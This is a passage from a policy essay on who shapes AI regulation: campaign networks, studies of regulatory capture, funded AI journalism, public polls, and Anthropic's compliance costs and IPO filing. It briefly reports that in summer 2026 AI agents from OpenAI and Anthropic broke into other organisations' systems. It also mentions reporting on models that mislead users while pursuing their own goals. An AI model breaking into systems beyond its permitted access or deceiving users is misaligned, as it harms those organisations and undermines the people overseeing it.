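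Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, made a similar point after the election, saying that anyone serious about regulation should build "a broad coalition". His network has an interest in saying so, but he is right, because a safety bill would need Republican votes in the Senate. This also helps to explain why Public First courts Republicans. In July it announced $15 million to support a dozen Republican members of Congress, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Several of the Republicans it backed lost in the same wave that elected its Democrats.

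Blocking a federal law is easier than passing one, which seems to favour Leading the Future, since it needs only 41 reluctant senators to stop a strict safety bill. But the network also wants Congress to pass a single national framework, which would need 60 votes too. Without that framework, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law remain law unless a court or the states themselves remove them. A deadlocked Senate would spare frontier developers new federal duties, as Leading the Future's donors might like, but it would also leave in place the state laws that Public First was set up to defend.

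## Academic studies of who influences AI policy

Campaign filings can show who paid for an advertisement, but not what a lobbyist told a Senate aide in private. Academics have looked for less visible kinds of influence by interviewing people who work on AI policy, sorting news stories and counting the sources in letters to federal agencies. Most treat the AI industry as a single interest, so their results are more relevant to the complaint about big AI companies in general than to Sacks's complaint about Anthropic.

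### Interviews with policy experts

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked what regulatory capture would look like in American AI policy and how companies might be trying to achieve it. They count a policy as captured if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, so both weak rules and rules that keep out competitors can qualify.

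Kevin Wei, the lead author, held 17 interviews online in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with people at European organisations. Wei and the co-authors did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Wei showed the interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

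| Channel of industry influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
| --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Intellectual or social status | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Interviewees described several kinds of agenda-setting. Some said companies had told officials that regulation would make America lose an "AI arms race" with China. An AI ethics researcher thought the focus on generated text and images let companies avoid questions about policing, surveillance and the military, a complaint similar to Bender and Gebru's. Others worried that voluntary policies shape later laws. The paper's examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the promises that several companies made to the White House in 2023. Of these concerns, only the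 last involves something a cautious developer is especially likely to do.

Most of the experts feared that regulation would be too weak or absent. Some feared lopsided rules that served one public goal at the expense of others. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to gain an advantage over competitors, and two of those three doubted that it was happening. A think-tank executive said that developers were not trying to protect their products through regulation because they had not yet turned them into successful businesses. Anthropic's revenue has grown quickly since then, so that reason is out of date. An economist thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. That is a good argument about start-ups, but it doesn't cover a rival that can afford the training and then has to meet the rules as well.

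The former congressional staffer came closest to the critics' account of cautious developers. The staffer suggested that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which would save them new compliance costs and force competitors to match them. Salop and Scheffman described the same mechanism, but this is one person's view of what companies may want, with no particular law as an example.

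Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had already been captured, and Wei and colleagues warned readers against concluding that it had. The researchers also questioned whether some companies and investors are sincere when they make self-serving complaints of capture, citing Andreessen among others.

The interviews are limited by a small sample that the researchers chose themselves. Showing interviewees a list may also have prompted some answers they would not have volunteered. Even if all 17 had named agenda-setting, that would only show how widely experts believe in it, not how many policies it has changed.

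The study may also be connected to the network that critics suspect. Wei was a fellow at RAND and a member of Harvard Law School, and the other three authors were at Harvard. RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center carried out the work with "gifts from RAND supporters". Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants to RAND may have helped pay for the study, but the acknowledgements don't name the supporters.

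The choice of subject probably matters more than the source of the money. Wei and colleagues examined only harmful influence by companies, a limitation they acknowledge. On outside funding for congressional staff, for example, they cite a Politico story by Bordelon about staff funded by companies such as Google and Microsoft, but not his investigation of Horizon. Their study therefore can't show whether safety-focused groups have more or less influence than companies.

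### A count of capture in news stories

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues studied press coverage rather than interviews. They listed 27 patterns of "corporate capture" from earlier research and media reports, then looked for them in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases.

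The most common cases involved "narrative capture", mainly the claim that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The study also describes a revolving door between government and AI companies, which Sunak's jobs at Microsoft and Anthropic would fit.

The leading narrative discourages governments from regulating, which is nearly the opposite of the fear-mongering that Sacks accuses Anthropic of. Vance made much the same argument against regulation at the Paris summit, one of the four events in the study.

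However, a count of news reports doesn't measure whether lobbying changed policy. Suppose one company persuades a minister to drop a reporting duty, and no journalist hears of it. Another company tells every newspaper in Europe that the same kind of duty would destroy innovation, but the duty becomes law anyway. The count would include no cases for the first company and perhaps a dozen for the second, although only the first changed a policy.

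The number also depends on what editors find interesting and on how many of them cover the same episode. Birhane and colleagues chose moments when arguments about AI rules peaked, so the articles probably contain more lobbying than an ordinary week's coverage would. To estimate the effect of lobbying, they would need some idea of what governments would have done without it, and newspaper articles rarely provide that.

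The classification also largely leaves out safety-focused groups, because it covers capture by corporations. For example, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's planned secondment to the British government would count as a case only if someone attributed it to the AI industry.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* urges policymakers and the public in its abstract to treat capture as "an emergency". Its count supports the more modest conclusion that the press often describes corporate pressure on AI policy, and that most of the pressure described is resistance to rules.

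### Who gives evidence to federal agencies

When a US federal agency plans a rule, it usually publishes a proposal and invites written comments from anyone, which it must consider before it decides. Agencies also ask for comments when they are only gathering information. Most of these comments are public, so they offer a rare chance to compare what companies and other groups tell the government.

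Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They removed comments shorter than two pages and near-identical letters from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. In a test on 101 comments that they had marked up by hand, the model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on the type.

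They wanted to test a theory called information capture, in which well-funded participants gain control over an agency's decisions by flooding it with technical material. If companies were doing this through public comments, their comments should contain more evidence than other people's. The authors found the reverse among comments of equal length:

| Commenter | Number of citations compared with businesses |
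| --- | --- |
| Universities | 2.40 times as many |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 times |
| Government bodies | 2.15 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 times |
| Individuals | 0.62 times |

In the model, a business comment of typical length contains about four citations, and a civil society comment of the same length about nine (4.01 × 2.32 = 9.3). Businesses also relied heavily on websites, citing 83% fewer research articles and 94% fewer legal sources than websites.

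These figures probably understate how much evidence agencies receive from businesses. Trade associations, which typically speak for companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies send fairly informal letters and leave the legal case to their associations. Companies can also argue their case through lobbying, the media and congressional testimony, none of which appears in this data.

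Of 779 commenters, 56% cited their own work at least once, but 38 organisations made 55% of the self-citations (2,093 of 3,817). Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions.

Safety-focused groups may well be among the 13, but Tran and colleagues list the 38 by type, not by name. Some safety-focused groups could be in a different category, because they classified a centre or subsidiary by its parent organisation. CSET, for example, would probably count as part of Georgetown University. Frequent self-citation is not necessarily improper. An evaluator such as METR might cite its own results because few others have run the same tests.

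The study's interpretation of its results is less well supported. The political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes an "issue advocate", who narrows a policymaker's options, from an "honest broker", who broadens them. The study calls civil society organisations honest brokers because they cited many kinds of source. But it did not record which policy each comment supported. A group that wanted a halt to frontier development could cite 40 sources of four different kinds and use every one of them to argue for a halt.

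They also write in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research, but the paper's results show otherwise. Universities produced 40.3% of the research articles they cited, while businesses produced 15.6% of the ones they cited. When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

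The study's categories are too broad to isolate cautious developers. Its business category includes Anthropic along with every other company that wrote to an agency about AI, and its civil society category combines safety-focused groups with organisations that have quite different concerns. The results therefore would not show whether Anthropic and a safety-focused group had sent an agency the same request.

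### Do public comments change rules?

A company or campaign that submits a well-referenced comment is trying to influence policy. Tran and colleagues review a much older body of research on whether such attempts succeed at federal agencies.

Early studies found little sign that businesses gained disproportionate influence by commenting on proposed rules. Later studies, with access to more data, found more evidence of it. The political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors found that agencies respond to both the number of comments and their content, and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have more influence than others on the final rules. In a survey by other researchers, 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. That probably favours organisations that can afford specialists, whether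 they are companies or well-funded think tanks.

Alexander Love (2026) analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of the decision. So if a federal agency cites Anthropic or the Center for AI Safety when explaining a future AI rule, the citation alone will be poor evidence that either group influenced the rule.

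Studies that use software to compare large numbers of comments with final rules have found at best weak associations between what commenters request and what the rules contain. Mass letter-writing campaigns seem to have little measurable effect, which may disappoint groups such as PauseAI that depend on public support. A match between a final rule and one group's wishes falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture.

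It is still hard to apply this research to AI. Tran and colleagues could not test whether comments had an effect because many of the proposals and information requests in their sample had not led to any regulation. Also, the most important American rules on frontier models so far are state laws, not federal regulations. The research on comments would become much more relevant if Congress passed a law like the FRONTIER Act and left the Commerce Department to write detailed rules.

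### Safety research as a substitute for law

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that AI companies' safety work can itself be a means of influencing policy. They build on an idea that the legal scholar Tim Wu developed in 2003 to explain file-sharing services such as Napster. Wu distinguished between avoiding a law, for instance by designing software that falls outside its definitions, and changing it, mainly by lobbying. Yew and Judge think technology can also be used to change the law. They compare the effect to backburning, in which firefighters start a small fire to stop a large one.

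Their main example is the evaluation of AI models for dangerous abilities. They describe a loop that works roughly like this:

1. A company presents its evaluations as rigorous enough to show when a model needs stronger safeguards. This supports a voluntary policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.
2. The company also describes the science of evaluation as "nascent", which becomes a reason to put off detailed laws.
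3. Companies, governments and universities invest in improving the science. The research makes evaluations look more authoritative, and voluntary policies based on them begin to look like sufficient regulation.

Yew and Judge discuss both of the most prominent cautious developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science of AI risk evaluations was at an early stage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" when he wrote about SB 1047 in 2024. Yew and Judge also point out that when Anthropic introduced its scaling policy, it assured customers that the policy would not affect current uses of Claude.

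A company could sincerely believe both steps one and two, even though they look contradictory. A test might be good enough to persuade a developer to be more careful, but not good enough for a court to impose a fine. Amodei also saw benefits in pushing AI companies to invest in the science, which suggests that he didn't only want to keep the government away. Yew and Judge argue that a technique can protect the public and still help a company avoid stricter rules, and they say they are not calling these techniques useless or insincere.

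Events after 2024 only partly fit Yew and Judge's argument. If voluntary policies were supposed to prevent binding laws, they failed in California and New York, and Anthropic supported the California law. But legislators built those laws around the safety frameworks that companies write for themselves, so Yew and Judge could reply that the industry kept control of the standards. Settling the disagreement would require knowing whether legislators would have passed something stricter if no company had published a framework. The California legislature did pass a stricter bill, SB 1047, which supports Yew and Judge a little, but Newsom vetoed it for reasons that had little to do with voluntary policies.

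The same argument applies to companies on the other side of the debate. Yew and Judge describe how Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, arguing that it was important for innovation, and largely got what it asked for. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked California for similar exceptions throughout SB 1047. Sacks treats open-source developers as victims of Anthropic's strategy, whereas Yew and Judge see open-source releases as another way to steer regulation.

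Yew and Judge interpret company documents and laws to argue that claims about AI safety can redirect oversight toward voluntary standards. They do not measure whether any of the tactics they describe worked, so Tran and colleagues overstated the finding when they later wrote that Yew and Judge "show" this.

Yew and Judge both list the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which works on AI safety, among their affiliations. David Krueger, a safety researcher who worked for the British taskforce, has made similar criticisms of the industry. He and two co-authors argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demands for more evidence can delay regulation, as they did with tobacco and climate change. Anthropic had used the need for more evidence as an argument against a safety bill, so this criticism suggests that people in the field are not simply serving the cautious developers.

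Other academics blame the demand for safety more directly. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, writes that the debate on the subject has already influenced some regulation, "perhaps in not so desirable directions", and worries, like critics on the left, that it may give harmful products a veneer of safety. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, is closer to Yandle's theory. It argues that public anxiety leads to calls for rules, and that lawmakers, who know too little to write them, turn for advice to the dominant companies, which have a stake in the outcome. This is a plausible account of how sincere campaigners could help large firms without meaning to. But both works make arguments about what may happen, and neither tries to measure how far safety-focused groups have changed a policy.

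### Studying safety-focused groups directly

The four main studies use different evidence, but they have the same blind spot:

| Study | Evidence | How it treats cautious developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wei and colleagues | 17 interviews | As part of the industry, with Anthropic's policy as one example |
| Birhane and colleagues | 100 news articles | As part of "Big AI" |
| Tran and colleagues | 2,664 public comments | As part of all businesses |
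| Yew and Judge | Company documents and laws | As examples, alongside Google and Meta |

None of the four studies estimates how much safety-focused groups have changed policy or tests whether cautious developers gained from it, so they can neither confirm nor refute the critics' charge against these groups. All the attempts at influence they found came from companies, but the researchers mostly looked at companies.

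Wei and colleagues acknowledge that other special interests can also influence policy, and cite as an example *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*, a 2023 paper by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and three co-authors. Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share beliefs about a problem and whom governments accept as authorities on it. The term describes the researchers who advised ministers before the Bletchley summit better than "lobby" does. But showing that such a community exists and that its members advise governments is only the first of the three steps.

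The Horizon fellowship could allow a more direct test. If more congressional offices ask for an AI fellow than Horizon can supply, a researcher could compare the offices that got one with similar offices that asked for one but did not get it. Both groups would already have been interested in AI, which removes one of the main problems with Politico's evidence. If the offices with fellows then introduced noticeably more bills on catastrophic risk, or different ones, the fellows would be a likely cause. However, fellows may prefer offices that are already planning a bill, and with a few dozen placements only a large effect would be visible.

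Researchers could also compare successive drafts of many bills, including ones that failed, with the proposals that safety-focused groups, Anthropic and its competitors had sent to legislators. They would need the dates of those proposals, since a phrase can't have come from a think tank's report if it appeared in a bill first. But many proposals never become public, and researchers probably know about Alstott's licensing plan and Anthropic's draft bill only because the press reported them.

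## Journalism, polls and survey experiments

Seven of the 17 experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that AI companies influence policy through the media. Safety-focused groups also try to shape public debate, by funding journalism about AI and commissioning polls. If this work has made the public more worried, a politician who regulates AI because voters want it may be responding to the groups indirectly. The groups deserve much less credit or blame for the regulation if voters would have worried anyway.

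### The Tarbell Center

Critics of funded journalism mostly object to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Cillian Crosson founded in 2022. Its fellows train for three months, then report for a newsroom for nine. Tarbell pays them between $75,000 and $135,000, according to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. Bloomberg, the Guardian, TIME, NBC News, CBS News and the Los Angeles Times have all taken fellows. Tarbell also gives grants to reporters and publishes Transformer, which questioned OpenAI's account of its links to Leading the Future.

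*Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in Manifund's database of AI safety grants, lists almost $26 million in donations to the center since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave 89% of this and Jaan Tallinn 8%. Nearly all the rest came from the EA Infrastructure Fund and the Future of Life Institute. The total includes $28,650 that came through Manifund. Tarbell returned that money in September 2026 because Manifund had decided to hire Caroline Ellison, a former colleague of Sam Bankman-Fried.

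The Tarbell Center is shifting its funding from individual reporters to whole newsrooms. Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that the centre would spend the $10 million by the end of 2027. The first grants are $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a podcast that NPR distributes, and $250,000 for an NPR desk that covers AI, politics and money, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*. Tarbell's earlier grants were at most $20,000.

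Crosson says one firewall separates the donors from Tarbell's work and another separates Tarbell from the newsrooms. Fellows and their editors decide what to cover. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support.

These safeguards seem stronger for a fellow, who works under an editor at an established newsroom, than for *Machine Gods*. NHPR's *'Machine Gods,' NPR's new podcast about AI, is a unique business deal* (2026) explains that the hosts own and produce the show and NPR licenses it. The larger of the two grants therefore supports a business whose owners also decide what the show covers. Kevin Roose, one of the hosts, said that Tarbell had not interfered when his co-host worked with it before.

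In the best-known dispute, NBC News did not at first disclose a funding connection. In late 2025 it reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised the company. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, revealed that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC because a Tarbell fellow had written the story and the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in it, funds Tarbell. NBC added a note about the connection. The institute has provided less than 1% of Tarbell's funding, but readers should have known about it from the start. OpenAI objected to the funding, and Tani does not report that the company found any errors in the story.

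### Does the money change the coverage?

The Tarbell Center is open about wanting to influence how people think about AI. In a fundraising appeal, it said it wanted reporters to treat AI with "at least the urgency" of problems such as climate change. Its *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* said that journalists could "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". These statements are good evidence that Tarbell is trying to set the agenda, but they don't show that it tells anyone what to write.

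The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. But most of its examples are about present harms, including deepfakes, cheating, biased models, data centres' energy use and chatbots that might encourage eating disorders. Only one, about models that mislead users while pursuing their own goals, is close to the catastrophes that Tarbell's donors fear most. If the examples are typical, Bender and Gebru would probably welcome much of this work.

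The Examiner did not compare the fellows with other reporters at the same newsrooms, so it is unclear whether Tarbell changed the coverage or most technology reporters were writing similar stories. The fellowship was also small, with seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

The partisan newsletter Amuse on X makes a better argument. *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It* claims that a funder doesn't need to edit articles if it can choose who writes them, and calls this "selection power". The point is sound, and it applies to think tank grants too. Its author also applied for a Tarbell grant and said that a rejection would show that the centre was buying a viewpoint, but one rejection would prove very little, since the centre could have many reasons to turn down an application.

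Tarbell says it selects fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". But in its fundraising appeal, it gives journalists' scepticism about large-scale risks from AI as one reason for poor coverage, and attributes that scepticism largely to their not having studied the evidence. A selector who believes this could easily mistake an applicant's doubts for a lack of knowledge, and so favour worried applicants without meaning to.

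The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, another partisan article, calculates that Tarbell's grants average more than $7,600 per article. It links this money to Anthropic through Moskovitz's investment in the company. But Tani found that some of the fellows' stories were positive about AI and others criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI. That is hard to reconcile with a publicity campaign for Anthropic, though investigating OpenAI may still help Anthropic as its main competitor. Tani still thought editors should hesitate before taking reporters who are paid by an organisation with a point of view. His employer, Semafor, had briefly taken a fellow but ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

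### What the companies spend on the media

AI companies fund journalism too. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reported that OpenAI would give the American Journalism Project another $5 million over two years and $3 million in credits for its technology. OpenAI also paid to help Axios open local newsrooms in four American cities.

OpenAI also bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show, in 2026. The reported price was in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's talk show acquisition points to the industry's image problem* (2026). If that is right, OpenAI paid several times as much for one show as Tarbell has ever received. The Columbia Journalism Review noted that Facebook and Google had earlier each committed more than $250 million to journalism over three years.

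The totals are not directly comparable, because much of the companies' money went to local news and business partnerships that had little to do with AI policy. Tarbell spends less, but it spends all of it on the subject its donors care about.

Journalism funding outside the AI dispute raises similar questions. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalism's Gates keepers* (2020) counted more than $250 million in journalism grants from the Gates Foundation. It also described an NPR story about a Gates-funded housing project, and every expert in the story had a connection to the foundation. The NPR reporter said the funding had not influenced the story. A study for the American Press Institute found "little evidence" that funders demanded editorial review, but the Gates Foundation helped pay for that study.

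Newsrooms that want outside money for AI coverage have an alternative to safety-focused donors. The Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that supports journalism, pays reporters up to $25,000 each to investigate matters such as surveillance and data centres. The Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) accuses technology companies of pushing "extinction narratives" and of capturing the media through grants.

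Both sides also bought advertising, but most of their election ads did not mention AI, so those ads probably did little to change people's views on it.

### What the polls found

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they prefer safety to speed. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports the best-known result, from a survey Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security. Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* dates the interviews to 25 April to 5 May 2025. Gallup found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% preferred the fastest development even with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for keeping the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

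Two other polls, neither backed by a safety group, got similar results. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reported an Axios Harris poll, and Balara (2025), *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported a Fox News poll. Safety-focused groups have also published polls, including the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, conducted another for Tarbell's publication Transformer, which reported it in *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*.

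| Poll | Safety group behind it? | Cautious answer | Share who chose it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup | No | Keep safety and data security rules, even if development slows | 80% |
| Axios Harris | No | Get AI right, even if progress slows | 77% |
| Fox News | No | Develop AI carefully, instead of racing to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% |
| Future of Life Institute | Yes | Slow, heavily regulated development | 73% |
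| AI Policy Institute | Yes | Required safety measures and approval by a government board before release | 73% |

Support for caution is slightly lower in the safety groups' polls than in the independent ones, probably because the groups asked about stricter policies. The groups' polls therefore do not exaggerate the general preference for caution.

The polls are less reliable as evidence of public support for particular policies. The Future of Life Institute found that 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The wording includes a benefit that almost everyone wants but no drawbacks, such as delayed medicines or a Chinese lead. The AI Policy Institute combined safety standards and government approval in one option, and 7% chose the alternative, no regulation of developers. Someone who wanted a transparency law like SB 53, without approval before release, had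 no good option.

Gallup's question is also vague. It combined AI safety with data security and did not specify which rules, so the 80% could include both people who fear identity theft and people who fear extinction. Opinion was more divided on particular measures. In the poll, 72% said independent experts should test AI systems before release, but only 48% wanted the government to do it. About as many people wanted companies to agree on shared rules (53%) as wanted the government to write them (54%), and respondents could choose both.

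In July and August 2025, a University of Maryland survey asked 1,202 adults about proposals before Congress. Many respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five proposals for regulating AI domestically. This is better evidence of a settled view than answers to a question that presents only one side.

Attitudes to AI in general depend much more on the question. Around six in ten of about 100,000 voters surveyed in the November 2026 midterms said that AI would do more to hurt society, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). But University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 45.4% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 34.9% that it would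 make life worse. People may have thought of new medicines when asked about science, and of unemployment and fake videos when asked about society. The surveys also covered different groups, voters in the first and adults in the second.

In the Wisconsin survey, 69.5% of respondents expected unintended harmful outcomes and 51.7% expected unintended valuable ones, so many must have expected both. A campaigner could quote either figure accurately while leaving out the other.

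British opinion seems similar. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that 72% of people in the UK would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulations on it, up from 62% in their previous survey (2022–23). The question doesn't mention catastrophe, so the result supports Labour's promise of binding regulation better than it supports ControlAI's proposed ban on superintelligence.

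Public support for regulation may not put much pressure on politicians. Only about a quarter of midterm voters called AI a "crucial" factor in their vote, while about nine in ten said the cost of living was a crucial or major one. A member of Congress could ignore the public's view of AI and lose few votes, which allows lobbyists on either side more influence.

### Other reasons for worry

The timing of the rise in public concern gives some idea of what caused it. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said so was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023, then was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

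The increase came in the year after ChatGPT's release, when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. Pew's figures don't separate the effects of these events, but Tarbell was then too small to account for much of the change. Concern didn't rise further as Tarbell placed more reporters. It might have fallen without their work, as people got used to chatbots, but there is no sign that funded journalism made the public as a whole more worried.

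Jobs are a more obvious cause. *How do voters feel about AI?* reported a November 2025 Fox News poll of 1,005 registered voters, in which 58% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created over the next five years and 10% expected the opposite. Unions and workers have their own reasons to raise job losses, and AI executives have predicted large losses themselves.

Data centres have made AI a local issue, because residents worry about electricity bills, water and noise. Parents worry about what chatbots tell their children, especially since a California couple sued OpenAI in 2025 over the suicide of their teenage son. Neither concern depends on believing in rogue superintelligence, but safety-focused groups can benefit from both, since a legislator who distrusts AI companies because of a data centre may be more willing to vote for a bill on catastrophic risk.

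In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. The break-ins gave people a real example of the loss of control that safety researchers had warned about, and the developers disclosed some of what had happened. The break-ins happened too late to explain why 80% preferred safety rules in Gallup's survey a year earlier, but they may have added to midterm voters' pessimism. Researchers trained by safety-focused groups may have influenced how the press interpreted the break-ins, but the press would have covered them anyway.

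AI safety and effective altruism groups seem to have followed public opinion more than they led it. People wanted caution for many reasons, and the groups offered specific policies that matched. They probably influenced the choice of policies, which most people know little about, more than the general demand for rules.

### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms?

Critics on the left worry more about which AI dangers the public thinks about than about how much it fears AI. One version of this complaint is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and so draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions this version and suggests that ChatGPT may instead have brought in the investment, which then made people worry about extinction.

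The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the diversion argument directly in 2025. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits, then asked how worried they were about different risks.

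Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but not less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more to begin with. This is evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern about AI, so that worrying more about extinction means worrying less about bias or misinformation.

The result is good evidence against the simplest version of the diversion argument, but one set of headlines is very different from years of campaigning. If each article about extinction lowered concern about present harms by 0.01 points on a five-point scale, an experiment of this size would almost certainly not detect it. Yet 100 such articles would lower concern by a full point if the effects lasted and added up, though the effects of single messages usually fade. The participants had also been reading about AI for years, so the experiments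 measured how a few more headlines affected people who already had opinions.

Polls provide a rough check on whether extinction warnings replace everyday concerns about AI over the long term. After more than two years of public warnings, Americans still had strong fears about jobs. This suggests the warnings have not replaced everyday concerns, although nobody can observe how strong those fears would have been without the campaigns.

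The experiments also don't test what happens inside governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the finding weighs against distraction among individuals, but says it leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and expertise. A participant can tick "very concerned" for both extinction and biased hiring software, whereas a committee with limited time or a funder with a fixed budget has to choose.

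Researchers could test this by comparing how committees divided their hearings, and agencies their staff, among AI topics before and after the safety campaigns of 2023. They would need to compare shares instead of totals, because interest in AI has grown so much that a topic could lose half its share of hearings and still get more hearings than before.

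## Whether cautious developers have gained

Finally, the critics claim that policy has left cautious developers better off. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so there is now much more evidence on this than when Sacks made his accusation a year earlier.

### What the laws cost each company

Public estimates of the cost of complying with frontier AI laws are scarce, and neither Sacks nor Amodei gave one in the August argument that Kahn reported. Anthropic's revenue gives an idea of how large the cost would have to be to matter. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts it at $16.8 billion for July to September 2026, or about $183 million a day. In the invented example of a disclosure law, an unprepared giant spent $20 million a year on compliance, which is less than three hours' revenue for Anthropic.

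Anthropic's actual contract with an outside evaluator costs much more. It has hired the consulting firm Accenture for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's current annualized revenue. The same contract would cost 4% of annual revenue for a developer making $5 billion a year, the level at which the FRONTIER Act would require developers to give an evaluator continuing access. A smaller developer would presumably need a smaller contract, but permanent evaluators would still burden it far more than publishing a safety report would.

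California's SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all written one by the time it passed. The companies differ more in how seriously they report risks. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI and some of Google's, but doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game. If he is right, the least careful companies can comply with little effort, and Anthropic gains very little from a law that binds them.

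Anthropic's compliance with California's SB 53 also weakens the theory that it turned its practices into law. The company wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin complained that the framework was weaker than the policy and had no binding provisions on the internal use of models. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. If such a document meets the law's requirements, competitors can comply without matching Anthropic's stricter voluntary policy.

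SB 53's revenue threshold exempts start-ups from the heaviest duties, but the law does not distinguish between open-weight and closed models. Meta therefore has the same duties when it publishes a model's weights as Anthropic has when it keeps them private. Amodei said in August that he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. SB 53 seems to fit that description, though some of his later proposals may not.

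### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its S-1 prospectus on 26 October. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* noted that risks take up nearly a third of the 335-page filing. In passages that Lansing quotes, the company told investors that the rules it advocates could increase its compliance burdens and "slow our growth relative to competitors". It also wrote that regulators had used its safety disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny, and might ask more of it than of "less transparent competitors".

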